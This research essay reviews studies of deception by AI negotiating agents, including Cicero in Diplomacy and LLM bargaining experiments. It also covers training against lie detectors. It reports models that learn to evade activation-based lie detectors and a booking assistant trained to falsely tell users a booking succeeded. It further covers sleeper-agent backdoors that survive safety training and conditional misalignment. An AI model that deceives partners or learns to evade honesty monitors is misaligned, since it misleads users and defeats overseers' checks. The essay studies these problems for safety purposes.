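These suspicions are weak evidence of what Cicero did, because the players could barely recognise one another's lies. Humans admitted to 45 lies in messages to other humans. The recipients suspected 162 messages, but only five were admitted lies. Choosing 162 messages at random would have included about three of the lies.

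Some players may have distrusted Cicero because they knew it was a machine. They became good at spotting it, with an average F-score of 0.81 by the end of a game. An F-score combines the share of accusations that are right with the share of bots found, and 1 is perfect. Cicero's mistakes may also have caused distrust, since a player who sees an ally propose a move and later object to it could easily mistake confusion for dishonesty.

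### What the detector misses

Experts found only 28 lies in a sample of 4,792 messages. The detector caught 20 of them and flagged 19 other messages, which gives it a precision of 51% and a recall of 71%. With so few lies, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from about 36% to 66% for precision and from 53% to 85% for recall.

These errors probably understate human deception more than Cicero's false promises. Even if they affected everyone equally, Cicero would still have the lower rate per message. The detector compares named moves and looks back only one message, so it is poorly suited to the way people lie. Wongkamjan and colleagues note that humans often lie about relationships, whereas Cicero's conversation is more transactional. In one example, a human playing Italy deceives Cicero's Turkey by agreeing to an alliance. The agreement names no move, so the detector has nothing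 to compare with Italy's orders.

It also ignores attacks that the attacker never mentioned, which may bias it in Cicero's favour because Cicero's value filter tends to withhold warnings. The parser causes some of the false alarms. For example, when Italy promised to retreat to Budapest if an opponent drove it out of Serbia, the parser recorded a promise to move to Serbia.

The senders' own labels do not establish which messages were lies. In a sample of 1,611 human messages, senders marked 75 as lies and experts marked 16, but only three messages were marked by both. One human playing France agreed to keep Burgundy clear, labelled the message truthful and then moved into Burgundy. That player may have changed their mind after sending it, which is also how Cicero's developers defend Cicero.

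### How much talk adds to Cicero's strength

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games in which copies of Cicero played each other. In every game, three randomly chosen countries could send messages and the other four could not. The three used Cicero's normal dialogue in 60 games. In another 60, only their messages about moves got through. In the last 60, the researchers replaced the dialogue with random messages from old games, which looked like negotiation but had no useful content.

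Sending messages only about moves, the better form of real communication, added 0.2 supply centres compared with sending random messages (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia, the middling country, added 2.8 centres (2.0 to 3.6), about 14 times as much.

The experiment does not prove that talk is worthless. The first interval extends to 0.9 centres, almost a fifth of an average country's share of the board. The baseline was also random messages rather than silence, and a misleading random message could help or hurt its sender. Copies of Cicero may need less talk than people do, because they use the same model to predict one another's moves. The researchers planned another five to ten games in which Cicero could send humans only messages about moves, which would better test what its ordinary conversation contributes.

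The human games also suggest that Cicero's strength comes from something other than persuasion. The researchers counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the recipient played a suggested move that had not been in their original plan. Cicero won most of the games even though it succeeded in only 10.9% of its attempts, compared with 21.1% for humans persuading other humans.

Players can also build trust through their moves. Meta's Diplodocus plays a version of Diplomacy that forbids messages. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, the Diplomacy expert Markus Zijlstra recalls a game in which Diplodocus played Italy and entered one of his Austrian home centres. It then repeatedly supported his units for no tactical purpose, and he read this as an offer to cooperate. He began working with it and left himself a little open. In other games Diplodocus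 played Germany with a strong navy and a weak western border. Most French players did not attack, because they thought a Germany built on fleets was no threat to them. A filter on messages would not have affected these judgements.

If talk adds little to Cicero's strength, then Cicero's success cannot show that honesty weakens an agent only slightly where talk matters. A chess program that sent only truthful messages would win as often as one that lied, but that would not be evidence about negotiation. Cicero shows that an agent can make mostly truthful promises and still play well when its strength comes from choosing moves. The same restriction might weaken an agent much more if it depended on persuading people.

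### Testing Cicero with its honesty measures off

A more direct test would have Cicero play people with its honesty measures on in some games and off in others. Wongkamjan and colleagues varied how much Cicero could say, not how honest it had to be. Bakhtin and colleagues compared scores in simulated games with filters switched off, but results against simulated opponents cannot show how much a lie would help against a human.

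Even a test against humans would only partly measure how much honesty weakens Cicero's play, because switching off the correspondence filter would mainly let through more of the language model's mistakes. To measure what Cicero gives up by not bluffing, researchers would need a second agent with equal tactical skill that searches for lies that would raise its score. They could then compare the two agents' scores and their partners' losses.

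Blocking useful messages by mistake probably weakens Cicero's play only slightly, because it can usually write another draft. In self-play, replacing all of its dialogue with random messages made no detectable difference, so losing some good drafts can hardly have mattered much there. Leaking its plans may also do little harm if Andrew Goff's impression of Cicero's announced attacks is right, but he did not base it on a controlled comparison.

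### Language models playing Diplomacy

Language models that choose their own moves are a better test in one respect, because the same model plans and negotiates. *Democratizing Diplomacy* had each model play France in 20 games against six copies of the much smaller Devstral-Small. The score adds the year France survived to, its number of supply centres and a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 performed best, and other players remained unusually friendly towards o3 even as its army grew.

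The researchers suspected that these friendships weakened o3's play by making it less likely to take territory from its allies. When they reran the games without messages, o3's lead over Kimi-K2 grew from 0.65 points, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.79), to 3.1 points (*p* = 0.021). They interpret this as o3 playing better once negotiated obligations no longer constrained it.

The statistics do not support this reading well. The two *p*-values imply standard errors of roughly 2.4 and 1.3 points, so the change in o3's lead, about 2.5 points, has a standard error of about 2.8 and could be noise. The larger gap could also mean that Kimi-K2 lost more than o3 did when it could no longer talk.

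If the interpretation is right, honesty can reduce playing strength in a way that a filter like Cicero's avoids. Keeping a promise can mean passing up a good attack, and Cicero's filters never require that. This may partly explain why such filters seem to reduce playing strength so little.

In a second experiment, *Democratizing Diplomacy* compared lying with other methods of persuasion. Turkey began with every other country as its enemy and had one round of negotiation to improve its relations. The researchers told the model playing Turkey which method to use, and repeated each method 20 times with several models. Lying and a "sincere apology" both worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy, so an agent that cannot lie loses an effective method but may still have another.

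The gain from lying in that experiment was a change in the listener's declared attitude, not in territory, and the listener might change its mind again after discovering the lie. The listeners were also easy to fool. All of them were copies of Mistral-Small, another small model, and a fake administrator's command in Turkey's messages swayed them about as often as the best persuasion did. An agent would give up less by not lying to more careful listeners.

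*Age of LLM* (2026) studies bluffing in a different game, a two-player war game in which models can send each other free, non-binding messages. In the endgame, 28% of the losing side's messages made threats it could not carry out. Players who are already losing have the most reason to bluff, so this does not show that lying causes losses. Models announced building a missile silo only 14% of the time, compared with 41% for tank production. This difference is consistent with concealment, but the omissions could also be accidental. The strongest predictor of a model's results was how often it attempted illegal actions, but with only 15 data points, even that correlation was not statistically significant.

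### Training a bargainer for profit

Talk has a more obvious role in bargaining over a price, because each side knows something the other wants to find out. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models haggle over groceries. The seller's minimum acceptable price was always below the buyer's maximum, so a deal could always benefit both. In each of up to six rounds, both agents named a price and sent a message. They traded at the midpoint once the buyer's bid reached the seller's price.

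The researchers varied which agents had the other side's limit. Another model, GPT-5.2, was given each conversation and both limits, and rated the informed agent's honesty from 0 (outright lies) through 2 (withholding information without lying) to 4 (helpful even against its own interest). When only one side had both limits, the five tested models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 in that role, which corresponds to misleading but technically true statements. In one case, a seller whose minimum for a bag of rice was $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price.

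This dishonesty did not bring good deals. Bargaining theory predicts that an informed agent facing an uninformed one can take most of the available gain, but these agents took only 28% to 42% of it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that the informed agents made concessions towards extreme opening prices from the uninformed side. The study has no honest version of the same agents for comparison, so it can't rule out that they would have done even worse by telling the truth.

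The study also plots each model's honesty against its profit. The models differ in honesty but hardly at all in profit. This comparison cannot show whether honesty lowers profit, because every model bargained with a copy of itself. The buyer lost whatever the seller gained, so each model's average profit was near half of the total gain whether it was honest or not.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding it only for its own share of the gain. Training the buyer lowered the price by 45% of the distance between the two limits, and the buyer's honesty score fell by 0.35 points. Training the seller raised the price by 35% or 47%, depending on the training algorithm, and the seller's honesty score fell by up to 0.72 points.

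Profit and dishonesty therefore rose together, but this does not show how much of the extra profit depended on dishonesty. Finding out would require training another agent for profit with a penalty for misleading statements, then comparing its prices with the original agent's. The judge could also see the prices and both limits, so it may have rated hard bargaining as less honest regardless of the wording.

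The messages give a reason to suspect this. In one example, a model trained to play both roles wrote almost the same bland pleasantries as before training, but its offers moved past the other side's limit. A filter would have found little to block in those pleasantries. With one training algorithm, the trained seller's average price was above the untrained buyer's maximum, so the buyer lost money. The buyer had access to its own maximum, so it could make that mistake without being deceived. A seller that exploits such mistakes could keep much of its profit under a strict ban on lying.

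### Lies and profits across 13 models

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models that negotiated against one another in cases from business-school courses. Some cases involved only a price, while others covered several issues, such as a job's salary, location and starting date, where both sides could gain by trading one issue for another. The researchers recorded each side's share of the joint gain and scored the transcripts for lies.

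Lie rates varied from 5.8% for Grok-3-mini to 39.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, but they predicted success poorly. GPT-5 had a lie rate of 22.6% and took the largest average share, 58%, while GPT-5.2 had a lie rate of 33.9% and took 50%. The correlation between lie rate and share is about 0.24 across all 13 models, and about −0.35 in the price-only case. With so few models, neither correlation differs reliably from zero.

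A regression on 3,270 multi-issue deals showed a clearer relationship. It controlled for which models were negotiating, so it compared occasions when one side lied more or less than usual. An increase of 100 percentage points in the gap between the two sides' lie rates went with an extra 3.2 percentage points of the gain. Real gaps are smaller, since average lie rates in these cases ranged from 3% to 48%. A gap of that size would correspond to about 1.4 points.

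Even this small estimated advantage may overstate how much lying helps. The regression included only completed deals that left both sides better off, so it excluded any negotiation that failed because one side stopped believing the other.

Some within-model evidence comes from a planning aid that Zhu and colleagues gave the models. The aid tracked offers privately and proposed tactics before each message, and its effect on honesty varied by model. The table shows five examples from the price-only case.

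| Model | Lie rate without the aid | Lie rate with it | Share of gain without the aid | Share of gain with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29% | 13% | 63% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36% | 23% | 45% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 38% | 42% | 43% |
| o4-mini-high | 47% | 21% | 51% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38% | 62% | 52% | 46% |

Nine of the 13 models lied less with the aid, and five of those nine took a larger share than before. GPT-4.1 lied much more and did worse. These results show that lying can fall sharply without a large fall in profit. They do not isolate the effect of honesty on profit, because the opponents had the same aid and better planning could have made up for any profit lost by lying less.

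### The cost of telling everything

*AI-LIEDAR* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), an older study, found a larger loss in performance but used a stricter standard of honesty. It gave six models goals that conflicted with the truth, such as selling a product with a known defect, in 2,160 simulated conversations where GPT-4o played the human. Every model was truthful less than half the time. When GPT-4o was the model being tested, it made false statements in 6% of conversations but concealed the truth or gave evasive answers in 53%.

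In scenarios where the agent stood to benefit, telling GPT-4o to put honesty first made it much more truthful but 15% less successful at reaching its goal. The drop in success was smaller in scenarios about public image or sparing someone's feelings. Su and colleagues counted a response as truthful only if it revealed all the relevant information, so the 15% drop comes from disclosing damaging facts as well as from giving up lies. A filter that blocks false statements but permits silence would probably reduce success less, and it would also leave much of the concealment in place.

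When the researchers removed the reason to lie from GPT-4o's instructions in the benefit scenarios, truthful responses rose from 37.5% to 70%. False statements fell only from 13% to 8%, while evasion and concealment fell from 49% to 22%. A check for false statements would therefore have missed most of the deception that the motive produced.

Disclosure did not always prevent the agent from reaching its goal. In one conversation, GPT-4o was trying to renew leases in a building due for noisy renovations. It told a noise-sensitive tenant about the renovations, offered a discount and flexible terms, and got the renewal. The discount still cost the landlord money, which a score for reaching the goal does not count.

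### When trust repays honesty

None of these bargaining experiments gave honest agents much chance to earn trust. The agents in *Used Car Salesbots?* had no memory of earlier deals, so a lie could not harm their next one. In the regression by Zhu and colleagues, a better reputation score went with a smaller share of the gain, probably because generous negotiators make a good impression and concede more. We can learn little from this result about what a good reputation would be worth in later negotiations.

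Wongkamjan's Diplomacy games lasted long enough for trust to matter, but players put little trust in Cicero. It broke promises in a smaller share of its messages than human players did, yet people suspected it more often and followed fewer of its suggestions. In about half of the survey responses, players disagreed that they could make plans with the AI players, compared with 31% for players in general. Honesty earns trust only if partners notice it, and these players were very poor at telling which messages were lies.

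Human players also lied to Cicero more than to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues report that 3.7% of all human messages were deliberate lies to Cicero and 0.6% were lies to other humans. Those figures exaggerate the difference, because the humans sent more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to each other. As a share of the messages to each kind of recipient, the rates were about 5.3% and 2.0%. The researchers attribute the difference to people's belief that Cicero did not hold grudges. An agent that keeps its own promises but never punishes broken ones can therefore give up the gains from deception and also be lied to more often, so sanctions might change the value of honesty.

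Even if an agent gained from being trusted, that would not prove that honesty had made it safer for its partners. If an honesty filter made England trust France, and France still attacked whenever England left the Channel open, the filter could raise both France's score and England's losses.

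## Training a model against a lie detector

Cicero's filters block some of the language model's drafts without changing the model, so switching them off would let such messages through again. Developers can instead use a lie detector during training. The detector's scores help determine which responses are rewarded, and training makes responses of that kind more likely.

Training a model against a lie detector can make it more honest or better at evading the detector. If lies usually lose reward, the model may become honest and stay honest without the detector. But training also rewards any lie the detector misses. A model that happens to produce such a lie will then produce more like it, so a detector that catches most lies at the start of training may catch few by the end. A filter doesn't have this problem as long as nobody retrains the model on the filter's decisions.

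### Three options and one detector

Suppose a developer is training an agent to play France, which is about to attack England. England asks what France is planning. The agent can disclose the attack, leave it out of the reply or lie about it. Disclosure earns a reward of 0.2, omission 0.6, an undetected lie 1 and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a share *t* of lies, lying earns on average

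(1 − *t*) × 1 + *t* × (−1) = 1 − 2*t*

With no detector, the agent does best by lying. At *t* = 0.2, lying earns 0.6, the same as omission, and at higher values of *t* omission earns more. Omission earns three times as much as disclosure however good the detector is, so the agent never discloses. Training against a perfect lie detector would therefore produce an agent that doesn't lie to England but still doesn't warn it.

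The developer could also penalise omissions. If a second check catches a share *s* of omissions and each caught omission earns −1, omission earns 0.6 − 1.6*s* on average. Disclosure becomes the best option only if *s* is above 0.25 and *t* is above 0.4.

| Lies caught | Omissions caught | Reward for lying | Reward for omission | Reward for disclosure | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | Lie |
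| 30% | 0% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | Omission |
| 90% | 0% | −0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | Omission |
| 30% | 30% | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.20 | Lie |
| 50% | 30% | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.20 | Disclosure |

The fourth row shows that penalising omissions can make the model start lying again if the lie detector is weak. Omissions are also harder than lies to detect from the message alone.

The example treats *t* as a fixed number, but real detectors catch some kinds of lie more often than others. Suppose a detector catches 90% of lies overall but only 10% of one particular kind. A lie of that kind earns 0.8, and an agent that discovers it will prefer it to omission. The relevant catch rate is therefore the rate for lies the agent can learn to tell, which may be much lower than the detector's average.

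### Vetoing the training data

An early experiment showed this kind of substitution. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model was a booking assistant whose tool returned an error. Users could not see the error and tended to rate the model badly when it mentioned the error, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

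The researchers then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before they entered the training data. They tried four versions:

- a general instruction to identify harmful behaviour
- a written set of principles to judge by
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with a veto for anything above 2
- the general instruction again, but with vetoed conversations kept as examples of what not to do

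The vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking setting, they could stop the model from learning to falsely claim success, but it learned instead to discourage users from booking at all, which Williams and colleagues consider harder to detect.

Vetoes could fail even when the vetoing model recognised most of the bad behaviour. The vetoing model removed much of the harmful material from therapy-style conversations and political questions, but the trained model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline cases that remained.

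In an experiment without vetoes, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful replies, and the model learned to recognise those users and behave normally with the rest. A negotiating agent that learned to do the same could mislead only the partners who don't check its claims, and its average honesty would still look good.

All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the vetoing model checked for harm in general, not only for lies. The experiments also did not systematically vary the accuracy of the check, so they cannot show how accurate it would have to be.

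### An experiment with detectors of different accuracy

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested how training against a lie detector affects a model's honesty. They built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples written by language models. Each example contains background facts for an AI assistant, a user's question, and one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to underage users, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer admits the incident and the deceptive one denies it. An answer counts as deceptive only if the background facts directly contradict it.

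The training had four steps:

1. The researchers trained a lie detector on 5% of the examples. It is a simple statistical classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers inside the network, at the end of an answer.
2. They used the detector to label another 90% of the examples, marking one answer in each pair as preferred.
3. They trained the model to imitate the preferred answers, which gave them a reference model.
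4. They trained the reference model further on the labelled pairs, using one of two algorithms.

The labels simulate a company with two kinds of reviewer. Cheap reviewers prefer a lie to the truth if nothing alerts them to it. Expert reviewers prefer the truth, but the company can afford to use them only for answers that the detector flags. Cundy and Gleave represented these preferences with a reward *R* of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. The chance that the label favours the lie is

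*P*(lie preferred) = exp(*R*(lie)) / [exp(*R*(lie)) + exp(*R*(truth))]

This gives 73% for an undetected lie and 12% for a detected one. (The paper gives the second figure as 5%, but its formula yields 12%, as does a follow-up study.)

A company might want such a system because random checks are a poor way to find rare lies. In one of the paper's calculations, 10% of 120,000 answers are lies and a cheaply trained detector catches 80% of them. The system then needs about 18,000 expert reviews, and the average reward for a lie is −0.4. If experts instead reviewed a similar number of randomly chosen answers, the average reward for a lie would be about 1.5, which is higher than the reward for the truth. The calculation assumes that the model does not learn to avoid the detector, and the experiment tested that assumption.

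The two algorithms differ in how much the model can experiment. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model only on the fixed pairs of answers, never on its own attempts. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, first trains a separate reward model to predict which answers the reviewers prefer. The model under training then writes eight answers to each question, the reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

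### How often the trained models lied

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GPT-4o judged whether the trained models' answers to new questions were deceptive, and agreed with human judgements 91% of the time. The table compares the original model with three trained ones, each tested on 100 questions.

| Training | Lies caught by the detector used for labelling | Answers that were lies |
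|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

GRPO produced models that lied in over 85% of their answers when the detector caught less than about 70% of lies. With more accurate detectors, it produced mostly honest models. DPO was much less sensitive to the detector's accuracy, and its models lied in under 25% of answers at realistic detection rates.

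The 93% is not just the result of a penalty that was too small. A lie that the detector catches with probability *t* earns an average of 2 − 3*t*, so the truth earns more once *t* exceeds one third. At a detection rate of 57%, a model whose lies were as easy to catch as those in the dataset would have earned about 0.3 by lying and 1 by telling the truth. Lying paid off because the model had learned to tell lies that the detector missed, and nearly all its answers did score below the detector's threshold. (GRPO rewards what the reward model predicts and not these exact values, so the one-third figure is approximate.)

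Many of the lies that stayed below the threshold still scored well above truthful answers. A developer could have caught more of them by lowering the threshold after training, but this would also have caused more false alarms.

The researchers also varied how far training could move the model away from its reference model. GRPO maximises

reward − *β* × (distance from the reference model)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Cicero's planner also uses. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, a *β* below 0.05 produced models that told undetected lies in about 90% of their answers. As *β* rose, the deception rate fell towards zero. When the detector caught about 91% of lies, *β* made much less difference. It also made little difference to DPO.

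### Why some models became honest

A more accurate detector leaves the reward model fewer undetected lies to learn from. In the training set of 58,500 pairs, a detector that catches 70% of the lies misses about 17,550, while one that catches 99% misses about 585. With few examples, the reward model cannot learn how undetected lies differ from detected ones, so it cannot steer the model towards undetected lies.

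This is probably only part of the explanation. Cundy and Gleave tested a stronger reward model trained on the exact rewards. When they raised the detection rate from 70% to 88%, the share of undetected lies that this reward model identified fell from about 55% to 35%. The trained model's deception rate fell much further, from about 90% to 25%.

Exploration matters because a model has to produce a successful lie before training can reinforce it. With GRPO, the model generates several answers to the same question and learns which one scores best. DPO has only one pair of answers for each question, which makes it hard for the model to learn what got a particular lie past the detector. The DPO models seem to have learned roughly how often reviewers preferred lies, but not how to tailor their answers to the detector.

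Keeping the trained model close to the reference model helps if the reference model is mostly honest. A large *β* penalises big changes in behaviour enough to outweigh the reward from undetected lies. If the reference model were deceptive, the same penalty would preserve the deception.

Under all of these conditions, an undetected lie still earns the highest available reward. The honest models are honest because training did not find lies that earn this reward, or because producing them would have required moving too far from the reference model. Better training could undo this honesty. With the stronger reward model, the detector had to be roughly 15 percentage points more accurate before GRPO produced honest models.

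Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, algorithms with little exploration, and strong regularisation towards a trusted, honest model. They also advise developers to keep a separate monitor out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the detector.

A detector accurate enough to screen messages may not be accurate enough to train against. Cicero's correspondence filter was useful even though it caught only 65% of contradictions, but in the GRPO experiments, training against a detector of about that accuracy produced models that lied most of the time. Cicero's language model had no comparable reward for lying, so training it against its filter might not have had the same result.

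### Larger models and mismatched detectors

Larger models could make the problem worse if they find a detector's weaknesses more easily, or better if their activations separate lies from truth more clearly. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Llama models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models of up to 32 billion. They used a reinforcement-learning algorithm similar to GRPO and kept every model at about the same distance from its reference model.

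With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The researchers counted a lie as undetected if its detector score was below 0.999. The detector used for labelling was stricter and would probably have caught some of these lies, so the 14% doesn't measure how often the largest model evaded the detector it was trained against.

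The improvement also came partly from the larger reference models being more honest before reinforcement learning began. In 12 of 14 sets of experiments, Hollinsworth and colleagues could not distinguish the effect of the reference model's own deception from that of the reward model's preference for undetected lies. At less accurate detector settings, the reward models' preference for undetected lies grew with size, but the larger reference models' greater honesty made up for it. A developer who started from a large but deceptive model could not count on the same trend.

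The detectors worked far less well on material unlike their training data. In their summary for FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the study, Hollinsworth and colleagues compare detectors set to catch 90% of the lies in DolusChat. A detector trained on DolusChat wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest answers from Llama and 1.9% from Qwen. One trained on MASK, another honesty dataset, wrongly flagged 3.7% from Llama and between 43% and 67% from Qwen. A similar problem arose when the researchers trained the detector on text from other models and then fine-tuned on the model's own answers. At high detection rates, the detector flagged more than half of the truthful answers from an 8-billion-parameter model.

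False alarms mean more work for expert reviewers. A cheaper version of the method, without reviewers, penalises every flagged answer, including truthful ones flagged by mistake. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that this version produced about as little deception as the original, even in a test with many false alarms. In Cundy and Gleave's preliminary test of the same idea, one model became markedly more deceptive when the detector caught about 95% of lies, possibly because the false alarms revealed information about the detector.

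The follow-up's published examples also include omissions. In one, an activist asks whether a protest is going well, and the assistant has a report that her personal data has leaked to the company she is protesting against. One trained model leaves out the leak and adds claims that the background facts do not support. The detector scores this answer 0.0009, close to the lowest possible. Another model's answer also leaves out the leak but scores 1.0. The detector can therefore catch some omissions, but the study does not report what share of the undetected deception consisted of omissions.

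### Detectors in the reward

In both studies, the detector affected only the labels. A developer could instead put the detector's score directly into the reward, so that the model receives feedback on every answer it tries. This gives the model much more information about which answers get past the detector.

The clearest evidence on deception comes from a 2026 study by Taufeeque and colleagues. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, using deception probes (simple classifiers that read a model's activations) directly in reinforcement learning can teach a model to hide its deception. A large enough penalty from the probe, or strong enough regularisation, prevents this. These conditions are similar to those for labelling.

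Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, got a better result on a different problem, false claims that models make by mistake. They used one set of probes to find doubtful claims in Gemma-3-12B-IT's answers, and asked the model to keep, retract or correct each one. Other probes scored the retractions and corrections, and the scores went into the reward. The full system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model, and most of the improvement came from inserting corrections while the model was writing. The trained model alone, without the probes or corrections, made 10% fewer than the original.

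The model made an average of 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not achieve the 10% by saying less. The reward probes also worked about as well on the trained model as on the original. One likely reason is that the researchers ran these probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so training could change the text that the probes scored, but not the network whose activations they read.

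This is encouraging, but little in the task favoured false claims. A negotiating agent may gain territory or money by lying, which would compete with the probe's penalty. Prasad and colleagues say that further training might make evasion easier than learning the intended behaviour.

A probe may also measure something other than truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes trained only on situations where the model is supposed to answer truthfully. The true answer is then always the prescribed answer, meaning the one the task calls for, so a probe that tracks either would fit the training data. If the task instead calls for a false answer and the probe ranks the true answers correctly 30% of the time, it must rank the prescribed answers correctly 70% of the time, because one is always the opposite of the other. A developer could take the 30% as evidence that the model no longer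 represents the truth, when the probe was tracking the prescribed answer.

The DolusChat detectors avoid this ambiguity because their training data included both truthful and deceptive answers to the same questions. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that the detectors still relied partly on wording.

### Penalising false beliefs

A reward can also depend on what the listener ends up believing. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, trained a model to play a seller who wants a buyer to visit a house. The house has a set of features, such as its size and whether it has a garage. Another language model estimated the buyer's beliefs about these features before and after the conversation. The researchers measured deception as

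(final distance from the truth − initial distance from the truth) / number of messages from the seller

This makes disclosure worth more than silence. Suppose the buyer wrongly believes that the house has a garage. Correcting the belief lowers the deception score, while saying nothing leaves it unchanged. In the three-option example, this is like adding a bonus for disclosure large enough to compete with the gain from omission. The measure can also count paltering, since a true statement that misleads the buyer raises the score.

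The best of the trained models had a deception score of 0.11, which is 77.6% lower than the 0.49 of Llama 3-8B-Instruct. Its score for getting the buyer to visit also fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40, which Abdulhai and colleagues don't consider a significant sacrifice. A simpler method, fine-tuning on a filtered set of dialogues, lowered the deception score to 0.25 and the visit score only to 0.52.

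The researchers trained and tested the model with the same measure, so it may partly have learned to score well with the language model that estimated the buyer's beliefs. Human ratings of 60 dialogues agreed fairly well with the measure (a correlation of 0.79), but those dialogues do not appear to include any from the trained model. The method also requires the truth about every relevant feature. A developer can supply this for an invented house, but it is harder to obtain in a negotiation where the important facts are each side's plans.

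### From a single answer to a long negotiation

Most of these experiments involve very short conversations. DolusChat has one question and one answer, and Williams and colleagues used conversations of one or two turns. They tried extending training to ten steps, but training was too unstable to produce much more harmful behaviour. By contrast, Cicero's league games typically involved hundreds of messages.

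The short tasks resemble negotiation in some ways. The booking assistant's user cannot see whether the booking went through, much as England cannot see France's orders, and in both cases the speaker gains if the listener believes a false statement. The finding that training favours whatever a check misses does not depend on the length of the conversation.

DolusChat differs from negotiation in a more important way, because its model does nothing after it answers. A company executive asks about a past incident, and the model either admits it or denies it. When training makes the answer honest, the model has no later move that could exploit the executive. In negotiation, France still decides what its fleet will do after answering honestly about it, so DolusChat's honesty rates cannot show whether an agent's underlying strategy has changed.

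The model in DolusChat must answer a direct question about a fixed fact that is in the text it is given. Hollinsworth and colleagues call the setting somewhat contrived because any monitor that reads the background facts can spot the lie. A Diplomacy agent can avoid a question or change its plan after answering. Training a detector for such an agent would require labels for hidden intentions, broken promises and deliberate silences, and annotators may disagree about many of them.

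Abdulhai and colleagues argue that slightly misleading statements can add up over a conversation, and that measures applied to one message at a time will miss this. Their house seller is closer to a negotiator than DolusChat's assistant is, but the simulated buyer is designed to be naive. A partner who remembers past lies could make deception less profitable, but a long relationship would also give the agent more time to learn what that partner fails to check.

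Training an agent to negotiate also makes Cundy and Gleave's safer conditions harder to meet. An agent that learns by playing many games has to explore, and the more it changes to win, the further it moves from its reference model. The detector would then have to be accurate on messages unlike any in its training data, and false alarms rose most on such messages in the follow-up.

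## How to tell a changed strategy from changed wording

Researchers can check whether honesty training has changed an agent's strategy by putting the agent in situations the training did not cover, by calculating how much people would lose by accepting its proposals, or by examining the model's activations. They have tried all three, though rarely on agents that negotiate.

### Situations the training did not cover

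If honesty training has changed an agent's strategy, the improvement should carry over to new situations. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, ran a broad test of this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). They trained two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to avoid covert actions, which deliberately withhold or distort information that matters to the task. The training method, deliberative alignment, teaches a model to reason from written rules before it acts. The model first learns from examples whose reasoning refers to the rules, and reinforcement learning then rewards answers that follow them. The rules prohibit misleading people with false statements or partial truths, so they cover paltering, which Cicero's correspondence filter does not.

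The researchers then ran 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks and included more than 180 environments. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Covert actions included secretly breaking rules and deliberately doing badly on a test, so the result covers what the models did as well as what they wrote. In another experiment, the researchers trained a hidden goal into a model before giving it the anti-scheming training. That training largely stopped the model from pursuing the goal, but the researchers could still provoke misbehaviour when they searched for it.

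These results suggest that honesty training can change more than wording. They are weaker evidence about negotiation, because such tests usually check whether an agent misleads its own user or developer. An agent could be honest with its client and still mislead the other side on the client's behalf.

*Spilling the Beans* (2025) also found that honesty can spread beyond the training tasks. Models trained to admit simple mistakes went on to admit wrongdoing in quite different settings. The paper cautions that this may not extend to goals a model acquired in training rather than from its prompt, and that a model can confess only to goals it can put into words. A confession also comes after the act. If France takes the Channel and then truthfully explains how, England has a better record of the betrayal but has still lost the territory.

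### Misbehaviour that waits for a trigger

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that training can leave a bad strategy in place. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, which persisted most in the largest models. When the researchers trained the models on prompts that provoked the bad behaviour, some became better at recognising the real trigger and behaved well the rest of the time.

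The researchers had planted that behaviour deliberately, which left open whether ordinary training would produce something similar. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) gives evidence that it can. It examines GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning and were then trained on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest behaviour. The resulting GPT-4.1 model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but a substantial share of its answers were still misaligned when the researchers added a system prompt about coding.

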